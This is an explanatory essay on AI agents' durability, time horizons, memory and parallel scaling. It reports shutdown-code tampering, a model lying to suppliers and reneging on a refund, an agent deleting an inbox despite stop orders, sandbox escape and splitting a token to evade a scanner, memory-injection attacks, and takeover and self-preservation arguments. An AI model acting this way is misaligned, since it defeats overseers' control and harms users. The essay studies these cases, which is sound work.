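It is also unclear how mortal such a system would be. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. In the first, the device carries out an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer knows, but someone who measured every resistor precisely enough could copy it. In the second, the computation relies on physical properties that a digital program cannot express, so no measurement would be enough to copy it.

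If copying were impossible, breakdowns would matter far more. At IBM's rates of 2% to 5% a month, between 22% and 46% of agents would lose their hardware within a year if nobody could repair it (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22 and 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Each replacement would have to learn the job from scratch.

### Does an agent need something to lose?

Ororbia and Friston see this vulnerability as an advantage. They think intelligent behaviour arises from an agent's effort to keep existing in surroundings that could destroy it. They draw on the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s to try to define life. A cell builds its membrane from nutrients that the membrane lets in, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that build it. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for the cell and poison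 is bad for it, regardless of what anyone else wants from the cell.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger applies this to AI. He argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, while a program pursues a target somebody else gave it. A language model does not build or repair its chips, and giving a good answer does nothing to keep them running. On this view, it has no stake in what happens and only imitates an agent. Jaeger concludes that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from the current kind of software.

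Others reply that an agent needs only a goal. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. If an agent has to move a company's records to a new database overnight, a shutdown at two in the morning would leave the job half done, so avoiding the shutdown helps it finish. This holds even if the agent has no body and does not value its own existence.

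The two sides mean different things by stakes. Jaeger asks where a goal comes from, and Omohundro and Bostrom ask what follows once an agent has one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who deserves the word "agent", which no experiment will settle. Their predictions about behaviour do differ in places:

- If self-protection needs a body to maintain, a software agent should protect itself only where training or instructions have specifically led it to, and it should never start looking after its own power supply on its own account.
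- If self-protection follows from having a goal, it should turn up with many unrelated goals, without anyone having trained it. It should also disappear when the goal is complete, or when shutting down would serve the goal better.

Experimenters have tested a small part of this. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before the last one. In some runs, several of OpenAI's models altered the shutdown program and carried on. The result fits Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction, because nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, but it doesn't rule out the other view. Developers train such models heavily on maths problems and reward them for finishing, so the models may have learned to get past obstacles in general. A better test would give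 models different goals, including some that a shutdown would help to achieve, and leave some agents running with nothing to do to see whether they took steps to stay on.

Jaeger's claim about ability is harder to test. He holds that living things cope with problems nobody has properly defined, but writing a marking scheme for a test requires defining the problem first.

Honeybees are a reason to doubt that self-protection comes from having a body at risk. A worker has a metabolism and meets all the other requirements for autopoiesis, yet she will sting a bear to defend the hive and die as a result. Evolution shaped her to protect the colony's offspring, and she protects herself only as far as that helps. We can predict her behaviour better from what selection favoured than from her need for food. By the same reasoning, the best guide to an agent's behaviour would be what its training rewarded.

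An agent that had to earn the money for its own server would be a harder case for both sides. It would stop running if it worked badly, much as an animal starves if it fails to find food. Jaeger could still object that the agent did not make its own chips. People who dealt with the agent would care more about what it was prepared to do for the money.

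## How long can an agent keep working without a break?

An agent can run for months if its server has power and somebody repairs it. It usually works for a much shorter time before a person steps in, often less than a minute. People often confuse these two durations with each other and with the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

An agent can easily stay on all day because its model runs for little of that time. OpenClaw, the harness from the social network for agents, normally runs its model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If each check takes 30 seconds, the model runs for only 24 minutes a day. The checks still use many tokens because each one resends the fixed material in the context window. At about 25,300 tokens each, 48 checks use about 1.2 million tokens a day, even if there is nothing to do.

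*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works after a user's message before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. One stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, compared with about 25 minutes three months earlier. These figures depend on what people asked for and how far they trusted the agent, so they don't show how long it could have continued.

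### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures how long a task an agent can finish. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

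*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length equals *h*, the agent has an even chance of success, because *t* ÷ *h* is 1.

METR measures an agent's time horizon by how long tasks take people. When the agents it tests succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours. Doing many short jobs doesn't extend the horizon, since METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

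*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and now considered her forecasts for software much too cautious.

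In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Fitting the curve requires tasks that are too hard for the agent, and METR was running out of them. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. If an agent solves nearly all of them, the results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. Cotra notes that the human completion times for the longest tasks were also often guesses. Her 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

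Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans can also push the central estimate up. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. METR updated it in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now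 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

### Why real work goes less well

METR's main tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. The November results were much weaker on work that needs judgment. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

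In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time isn't reliability. Under METR's formula with *b* = 1, an agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a 99% chance on tasks 1/99 as long. A 12-hour horizon at 50% would be three hours at 80% and about seven minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A 50% horizon is still informative when answers are easy to check, since the user can discard the failures.

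Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The same news article reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training but only 25% of jobs writing code for inference systems.

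Agents succeeded at 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research, so their 50% horizon there would be around three hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The data support him on the size of the gap but are weaker evidence that it is growing, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the models improve.

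METR warns against reading its time horizons as a measure of a professional's ordinary work. People who attempt its tasks know as little about the project as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone who has worked on it for a year. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than a day's work for an experienced employee.

### How an agent keeps going

A long run starts with the same loop as the README example. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used agents and found that all of them had this loop and a memory that outlasts a session. Claude Code and two others could also start themselves on a schedule, while Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI had only partial support for this.

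An ordinary timer, which needs no AI, starts the harness on schedule. The harness then builds a prompt from stored instructions and notes. The model has no information about how much time has passed unless the prompt or a tool supplies the date. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted whatever time a tool returned, so an agent with a wrong clock could send a reminder on the wrong day.

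The history eventually fills the context window. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, with 25,000 for fixed instructions and 5,000 for a summary of earlier work. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the window is full after 85 steps. The harness then has the model write a new summary, removes the full history from the window and continues. A job of 1,000 steps needs about eleven summaries.

Each summary replaces 175,000 tokens with 5,000, so about 97% of the text disappears. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 57% chance of surviving all eleven (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Summaries easily lose exact wording, the reasons for decisions, and failed attempts, which the agent may then repeat. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which standing instructions disappeared too. Designers can prevent this by keeping these instructions in the fixed material that goes into every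 prompt unchanged.

Agents also keep notes on disk. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, compare this to virtual memory, which lets a computer move data that doesn't fit in its main memory to disk and fetch it back when a program needs it. The comparison slightly overstates what agents can do, because a computer automatically gets back exactly what it stored, while an agent gets back only what it wrote down, and only if it opens the right file.

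For very long projects, the harness can start a new instance with an empty history. Anthropic engineer Justin Young described two problems with this in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Some instances tried to build a whole web application at once and ran out of context, leaving half-finished code with no explanation. Later instances sometimes saw that much of the application existed and declared the project complete.

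Young's solution works like a good shift handover. The first instance wrote a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later instance read the file, checked that the application still worked, built one feature, tested it and updated the notes. This preserves the state of the project well, but the reasons behind earlier choices are lost unless someone writes them down.

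| Hand-over | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| One step to the next | All the text in the history | No text; the server can recalculate its intermediate results |
| Summary of a full window | Fixed instructions and the summary | Most exact wording, reasons and failed attempts |
| Notes on disk | Whatever the agent wrote down | Anything it left out or never reads again |
| Fresh instance | Fixed instructions, notes and project files | The rest of the history, including any confusion in it |

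### Errors over a thousand steps

If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, a single error ruins the job and errors are independent, its chance of getting through *n* steps is:

*chance of finishing = pⁿ*

If the agent has a 99.9% chance of completing each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat said that 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. The formula gives such a system a 36% chance of completing all 20.

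These figures assume that nobody repairs anything. A coding agent that runs its program and sees an error message can fix the fault before moving on. Let *e* be the error rate and *c* the share of errors that a check catches, and suppose the agent repeats a step whenever the check finds a fault. The rate of errors that get through is then roughly:

*e × (1 − c)*

A check that catches 90% of errors reduces an error rate of 0.1% per step to about 0.01%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance of completing 5,000 rises from under 1% to 61%.

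Meyerson and colleagues took this much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The program asked the model for one move at a time, repeating each call until one answer was three votes ahead. If there are only two possible answers and each call is right 99.9% of the time, the wrong one wins about once in a billion moves. The program finished without an error, though it needed at least three calls per move. But the researchers had given the model the method for solving the puzzle, and few real jobs divide into a million moves with known rules.

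Voting and retrying help much less when a model makes the same mistake every time. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Three attempts at each task would raise the share it solves at least once from 50% to only 62.5%, and no number of attempts would raise it above about 67%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would raise the share to 87.5%.

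An agent's earlier errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the history, the models made more errors of their own. Models that wrote out their reasoning largely avoided this effect. For other models, starting a fresh instance could improve accuracy, because it removes the earlier mistakes along with the rest of the history.

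### Simulated businesses and long coding projects

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a vending machine business. In the first version, which Backlund and Petersson published in 2025, the agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered stock by email and set prices. It also kept notes, because its context window held only 30,000 tokens. A run could last up to 2,000 messages. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried it once finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

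Small misunderstandings caused some of the collapses. In one run, the agent wrongly thought a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine and concluded that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when the context window filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

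Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a harder version that simulates a full year. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund but then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. A model that can keep pursuing its goal through a simulated year of running a business can also follow a bad policy for that long.

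Coding projects offer better checks, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. He reported in February 2026 that the work took about two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, with several agents working at once. Whenever a session ended, a simple loop started a new one, which picked up the work from progress files. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux, a widely used operating system. Towards the end, however, new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked.

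Carlini put much of his effort into the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. He could also compare their output with that of an existing compiler, but companies rarely have a finished product to check a new one against.

Lin and colleagues repeat a claim that a customer of the software company Augment Code used AI to finish a project in two weeks that the customer's technology chief had expected to take four to eight months. There is no way to know how good that estimate was. They also cite a report in which engineers used AI for about 60% of their work but could fully delegate only 0 to 20% of tasks.

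Other experiments study drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents trade shares in a simulation and exposed them to pressures that conflicted with their assigned goal. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent.

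*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. The researchers then gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. When a harness passes a history from a cheap, weaker model to an expensive, stronger one, the stronger model may not correct any drift it inherits.

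### Always-on assistants

OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 because it let people run an always-on agent on a computer at home. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that his agent did eight hours of work while he slept, organising files, drafting three project plans and booking travel. Goldman contrasts his enthusiasm with the experience of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta.

Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before it acted on her email. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began deleting everything and ignored her messages to stop, so she had to run to the computer. She wrote that the large inbox had filled the context window and that her instruction was lost when the harness summarised the history. The tests could not reveal this fault because the test inbox was too small to trigger a summary.

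Other users had better results with limited errands. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. The agent agreed on a time by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him when it was done. He still compared such agents to a toddler that needs watching, and said he would not let one answer customer feedback while he slept.

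Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, thinks agents suit work where mistakes do little harm, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and picking out interesting items. He argues that for most business processes, making an agent reliable takes more effort than the agent saves. He gave these opinions in February 2026, and models have improved since. The harm a mistake could do still limits what people can hand over, since deleting an inbox is much worse than missing a website.

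### False and planted memories

Yue noticed her agent's mistake within minutes, but an error that causes no visible damage can last much longer. Suppose a coding agent misreads a requirement at step 20. It writes code that matches the misreading, then tests that match the code, then a note that the feature is finished. Every later check passes, and the next instance takes the note as fact. The person who eventually finds the mistake has to undo everything built on it.

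An attacker can also plant a false memory. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT's Mac app sent whatever the user typed to a server Rehberger controlled. The user only had to open the page through ChatGPT once. OpenAI blocked this way of stealing data.

An attacker could also exploit an agent's saved history. Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into the stored transcript of a session and resumed it in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three loaded the forgery as a message from the user. The experiment did not measure how often a model would act on such a message, and an attacker would first need a way to change files on the user's computer. But coding agents routinely change files, so a malicious package installed by the agent could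 provide that access.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes its staff's use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the behaviour that led the company to pause that use. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model followed the challenge's public instructions, which were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox that was supposed to block access to outside sites. It searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

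OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own record attempts. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, credited OpenAI's model in its entry.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its request because it contained an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the full token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

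In both cases, the model had a task and treated a security measure as one more obstacle to it, which doesn't require a wish to escape or survive. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier, an agent that makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A sandbox that was adequate for earlier models could therefore fail against a more persistent one, even if no single attempt was any cleverer.

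OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and it trained this model to remember them. It built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole session, since each action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no numbers, and safeguards built in response to known incidents should do well on those incidents. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

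One of the actions the monitor missed began when some file searches had stalled and every command the model ran was hanging. The model issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

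## How many agents can run at once, and what do the extra ones add?

An owner who wants more work done by Friday can start a second agent, or a thousand, if she has the chips to run them. The cluster that trained a large model could then run between a few thousand and a hundred thousand instances of it. Extra agents help a great deal with some jobs, such as searching many sources, but make others go worse.

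### Batching

A server processes simultaneous requests from many users as a batch. The chips fetch the weights of the first layer from memory and apply them to the newest token in every conversation, then do the same with the second layer, and so on. Each pass through the layers adds one token to each conversation. When a conversation finishes, a waiting request takes its place in the next pass.

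Batching saves a lot of time because fetching the weights is the slow part. A server with eight H100s takes 2.6 milliseconds to fetch the weights of a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each. In that time its chips can do about 42 trillion operations, at a rate of about 16,000 trillion a second. Writing a token takes only 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The server could therefore write one token in each of 300 conversations in about the time it takes to write one token in a single conversation.

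Agents benefit less from batching than chat users do, because their longer histories leave more intermediate results to store and reread. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 570 after the weights. In Llama 3, a history of 128,000 tokens takes up 42.9 gigabytes, so only 13 such conversations fit. More than 800 would fit if each history were 2,000 tokens. With 13 long conversations running, each pass reads about 628 gigabytes and takes 23 milliseconds, so each agent gets 43 tokens a second, compared with 240 if it ran alone. Together the 13 agents write only about 2.3 times as much as one would alone, because the chips read the weights once for the whole batch but must read each agent's history separately.

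Operators can save some memory by letting agents that start from the same instructions share the intermediate results for that text. Many newer models also store intermediate results in a compressed form.

### What the training cluster could run afterwards

A company that has just finished training a model has a large cluster of chips free. The number of instances that cluster could run depends on four quantities:

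- *N*, the number of weights the model uses for each token
- *D*, the number of tokens in the training data
- *T*, the training time in seconds
- *r*, the number of tokens each instance processes per second

Running the model takes about 2 operations per weight per token. Training takes about 6, because the chips also work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight, which costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The whole training run therefore takes 6*ND* operations, and the cluster does 6*ND* ÷ *T* of them per second. If it works equally hard at inference, then:

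*tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T*

*instances = 3D ÷ (T × r)*

A model's size doesn't change how many copies its training cluster can run. A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it in the same time also requires a proportionally larger cluster.

A realistic value for *D* is 15 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives about that number for the model's main stage of training on text and images. If training takes 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and each instance runs at 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 116,000 instances.

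This number is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second at inference than in training because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. At a quarter of the training rate, the number falls to 29,000. The value of *r* must also include the new text an agent reads, which can be far more than it writes.

Memory may set a lower limit than arithmetic. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days takes about 2,000 H100s, if each does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what large training runs achieve. Those H100s would fill 250 servers, and each server would have to hold about 460 of the 116,000 instances. Each instance would then have 1.2 gigabytes, enough for a history of about 3,800 tokens. If each instance held the 25,300 tokens of fixed material that an OpenClaw agent started with, and they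 shared none of it, the cluster could hold about 17,000 instances. With full histories of 128,000 tokens, it could hold about 3,250.

Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime. If every agent waits half the time, the same computing capacity can serve twice as many agents. The server can move a waiting agent's intermediate results to cheaper memory, or delete them and recalculate them when the tool finishes.

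### Estimates from 12,000 to billions

Sotala estimated in 2012 that a single digital mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. The estimate starts from Folding@Home, a project in which 290,000 volunteers' computers together did about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 3.4 billion each. Sotala supposed that future personal computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind would need 10¹³ operations a second. One study had found networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers. Together these figures give:

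*350,000 × (3.4 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000*

Each copy would need about 30 home computers working together. The number of machines an intruder can take over limits how many copies can run, whereas a company that runs agents on its own servers is limited by what it can buy.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a much larger number in a 2022 essay. He wrote that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He argued that if that many AIs wanted to disempower humanity, human-level skill would be enough.

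Karnofsky's number is consistent with a training run of 10³⁰ operations for an AI that takes 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used in training would be enough to run that AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years. In the example above, it would be enough for only 28,500 years of work at 50 tokens a second, so the ratio of training computation to running computation is about 11,000 times as large in Karnofsky's case. His argument also depends on the copies working together against people, which doesn't follow from their number.

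*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a Rethink Priorities report, estimates how many "digital minds" people will use. An AI system counts as one if it shows enough visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it is conscious. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. In the median estimate, the largest group is consumer AI, such as virtual friends and personal secretaries.

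These numbers are hard to compare with a count of running instances, because Shiller counts roles. If one model on one cluster talks to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred digital minds. Shiller assumes a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, or 3.6% of the time. A hundred million virtual friends would need 3.6 million running instances on average, though more in the evening.

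Shiller expects demand to limit the number of agents more than computing power will, because chip makers have kept up with demand for half a century and many people may not want a machine with a personality. The first reason looks weak for the next few years, since many AI data centres have already run out of electrical power, but it is stronger for 2050.

Anthropic reported that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026 (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". This excludes agents on the company's other platforms and all those run by its customers. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made that month. If those were all of the month's decisions, each of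 the 30,000 agents made one about every 80 seconds on average. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could write 4,000 tokens in that time, so many agents were probably waiting for tools or experiments.

### Hanson's limit

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that hardware and wages would determine how many digital workers exist, by which he meant uploads (human minds copied into software). If anyone can copy a willing worker, employers will keep adding copies until the last one earns only what it costs to run.

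Suppose a company has agents search its code for security holes. The first agents find the easy ones, so the *n*th agent finds holes worth 100 ÷ *n* dollars an hour. If an agent costs $2 an hour to run, the company should stop at 50. Together, those 50 agents find holes worth about $450 an hour and cost $100, but the fiftieth adds only the $2 it costs to run. If the running cost halves to $1, the company should run 100.

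Competition extends this limit to everyone who does the same work. A customer will not pay one agent $9 an hour if another copy will do the job for slightly more than $2. Hanson therefore expected wages to fall to the cost of keeping a machine running. He imagined billions of digital minds in the space of one skyscraper, paying rents that most people could not afford.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that wages at this level may be too low for people to live on. Copying also speeds up population growth, so changes that would take people centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. If chips remain scarce, an owner would have a reason to delete an older mind as soon as a newer one could earn more on the same hardware.

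Today's agents aren't paid wages, so the effect would appear in the price of their work. It would affect people's wages only in jobs where an agent is a close substitute for a person. The argument also assumes that chip makers can keep producing chips as long as copies earn enough to cover their costs. When chips or power run short, server rents rise until only the more valuable uses remain. Hanson's rule still holds then, but each copy costs more to run and there are fewer copies.

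The same test works inside a single project. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing two designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent is worth adding. It draws on research into firms, which become more efficient as they grow but less efficient past some size.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and agents can divide 90 of those hours among themselves. The other 10 have to happen in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. With 100 agents, the 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the job takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast. A thousand agents would make it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of agents could make it more than 10 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general formula, where *f* is the share of the work that agents can divide and *n* is the number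 of agents:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)*

An agent can stop when it finishes its part of a job, and its owner then stops paying for it. If splitting the job created no extra work, a hundred agents would cost the same as one and finish much sooner. The extra cost comes from agents repeating each other's work, explaining things to each other or waiting.

Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who replied to Amdahl that in practice people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the divisible part grows while the rest stays about the same. If the 100 agents have 9,000 hours of divisible work and the same 10 hours of sequential work, they finish in 100 hours. One agent would need 9,010 hours, so the team is about 90 times as fast. Extra agents therefore add more when the task is to read ten thousand documents than when it is to read one difficult document.

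In many companies, the part of a job that cannot be divided among agents is the work people do. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The same article describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if people's work on each job takes less than 1% of the time the whole job takes now. A company that still wants people to read all its code will not achieve that gain by adding agents.

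Uneven division also slows a team down. *Kimi K2.5* measures the length of a job in "critical steps". The job runs in stages, and in each stage the main agent either acts itself or starts a group of sub-agents. The stage takes as long as the main agent's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

*critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)*

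For example, a main agent takes one step to start four sub-agents, which run in parallel and need 10, 10, 10 and 30 steps. The five agents do 61 steps of work in total, but the job takes only the time of 31 steps. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) defines the ideal speed-up as the ratio of these two numbers, which is about 2 here. If each sub-agent had 15 steps, the job would take the time of 16 steps and the speed-up would be 3.8.

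### Several attempts at the same task

The simplest way to use extra instances is to give them all the same task and keep the best answer. In 2022, the AI company DeepMind entered its AlphaCode system in programming contests. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, threw out the ones that failed the example tests, and submitted no more than ten of the rest. It ranked around the middle of the human competitors.

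Brown and colleagues studied the method more systematically in 2024, giving an open-weight model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On maths problems, the share with at least one correct answer also kept rising with more attempts, but the usual ways of picking the right answer stopped improving after a few hundred. Without a test to run, it may be impossible to tell which of hundreds of answers is correct.

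Agents that use a computer's screen, mouse and files are harder to run this way, because each attempt needs its own computer. Ten agents trying different ways of reorganising the same folder would disturb each other's work. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) found in *TClone* that copying the workspace can take longer than running the model, which accounted for less than half of the total time with two standard methods. Their system lets the copies share memory and files until one changes something, and it copies a workspace up to 4.9 times as fast. Whole tasks took roughly half to two-thirds as long with it.

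A copied workspace protects the user's files but not the outside world. If all ten agents press "send" on an order form, the shop receives ten orders. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that the system should hold back such actions until someone chooses which attempt to keep.

### When teams help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation. There were four kinds of team:

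- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- Centralised: a lead agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also talk to each other.

Every team had the same tools, instructions and total step limit as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps. The table gives the change in average score compared with one agent.

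| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% on average and a centralised team scored 63%. The single agent searched for news of a merger, looked up some company filings and ran out of steps before covering everything. Agents in a team could look into different sides of the merger at the same time.

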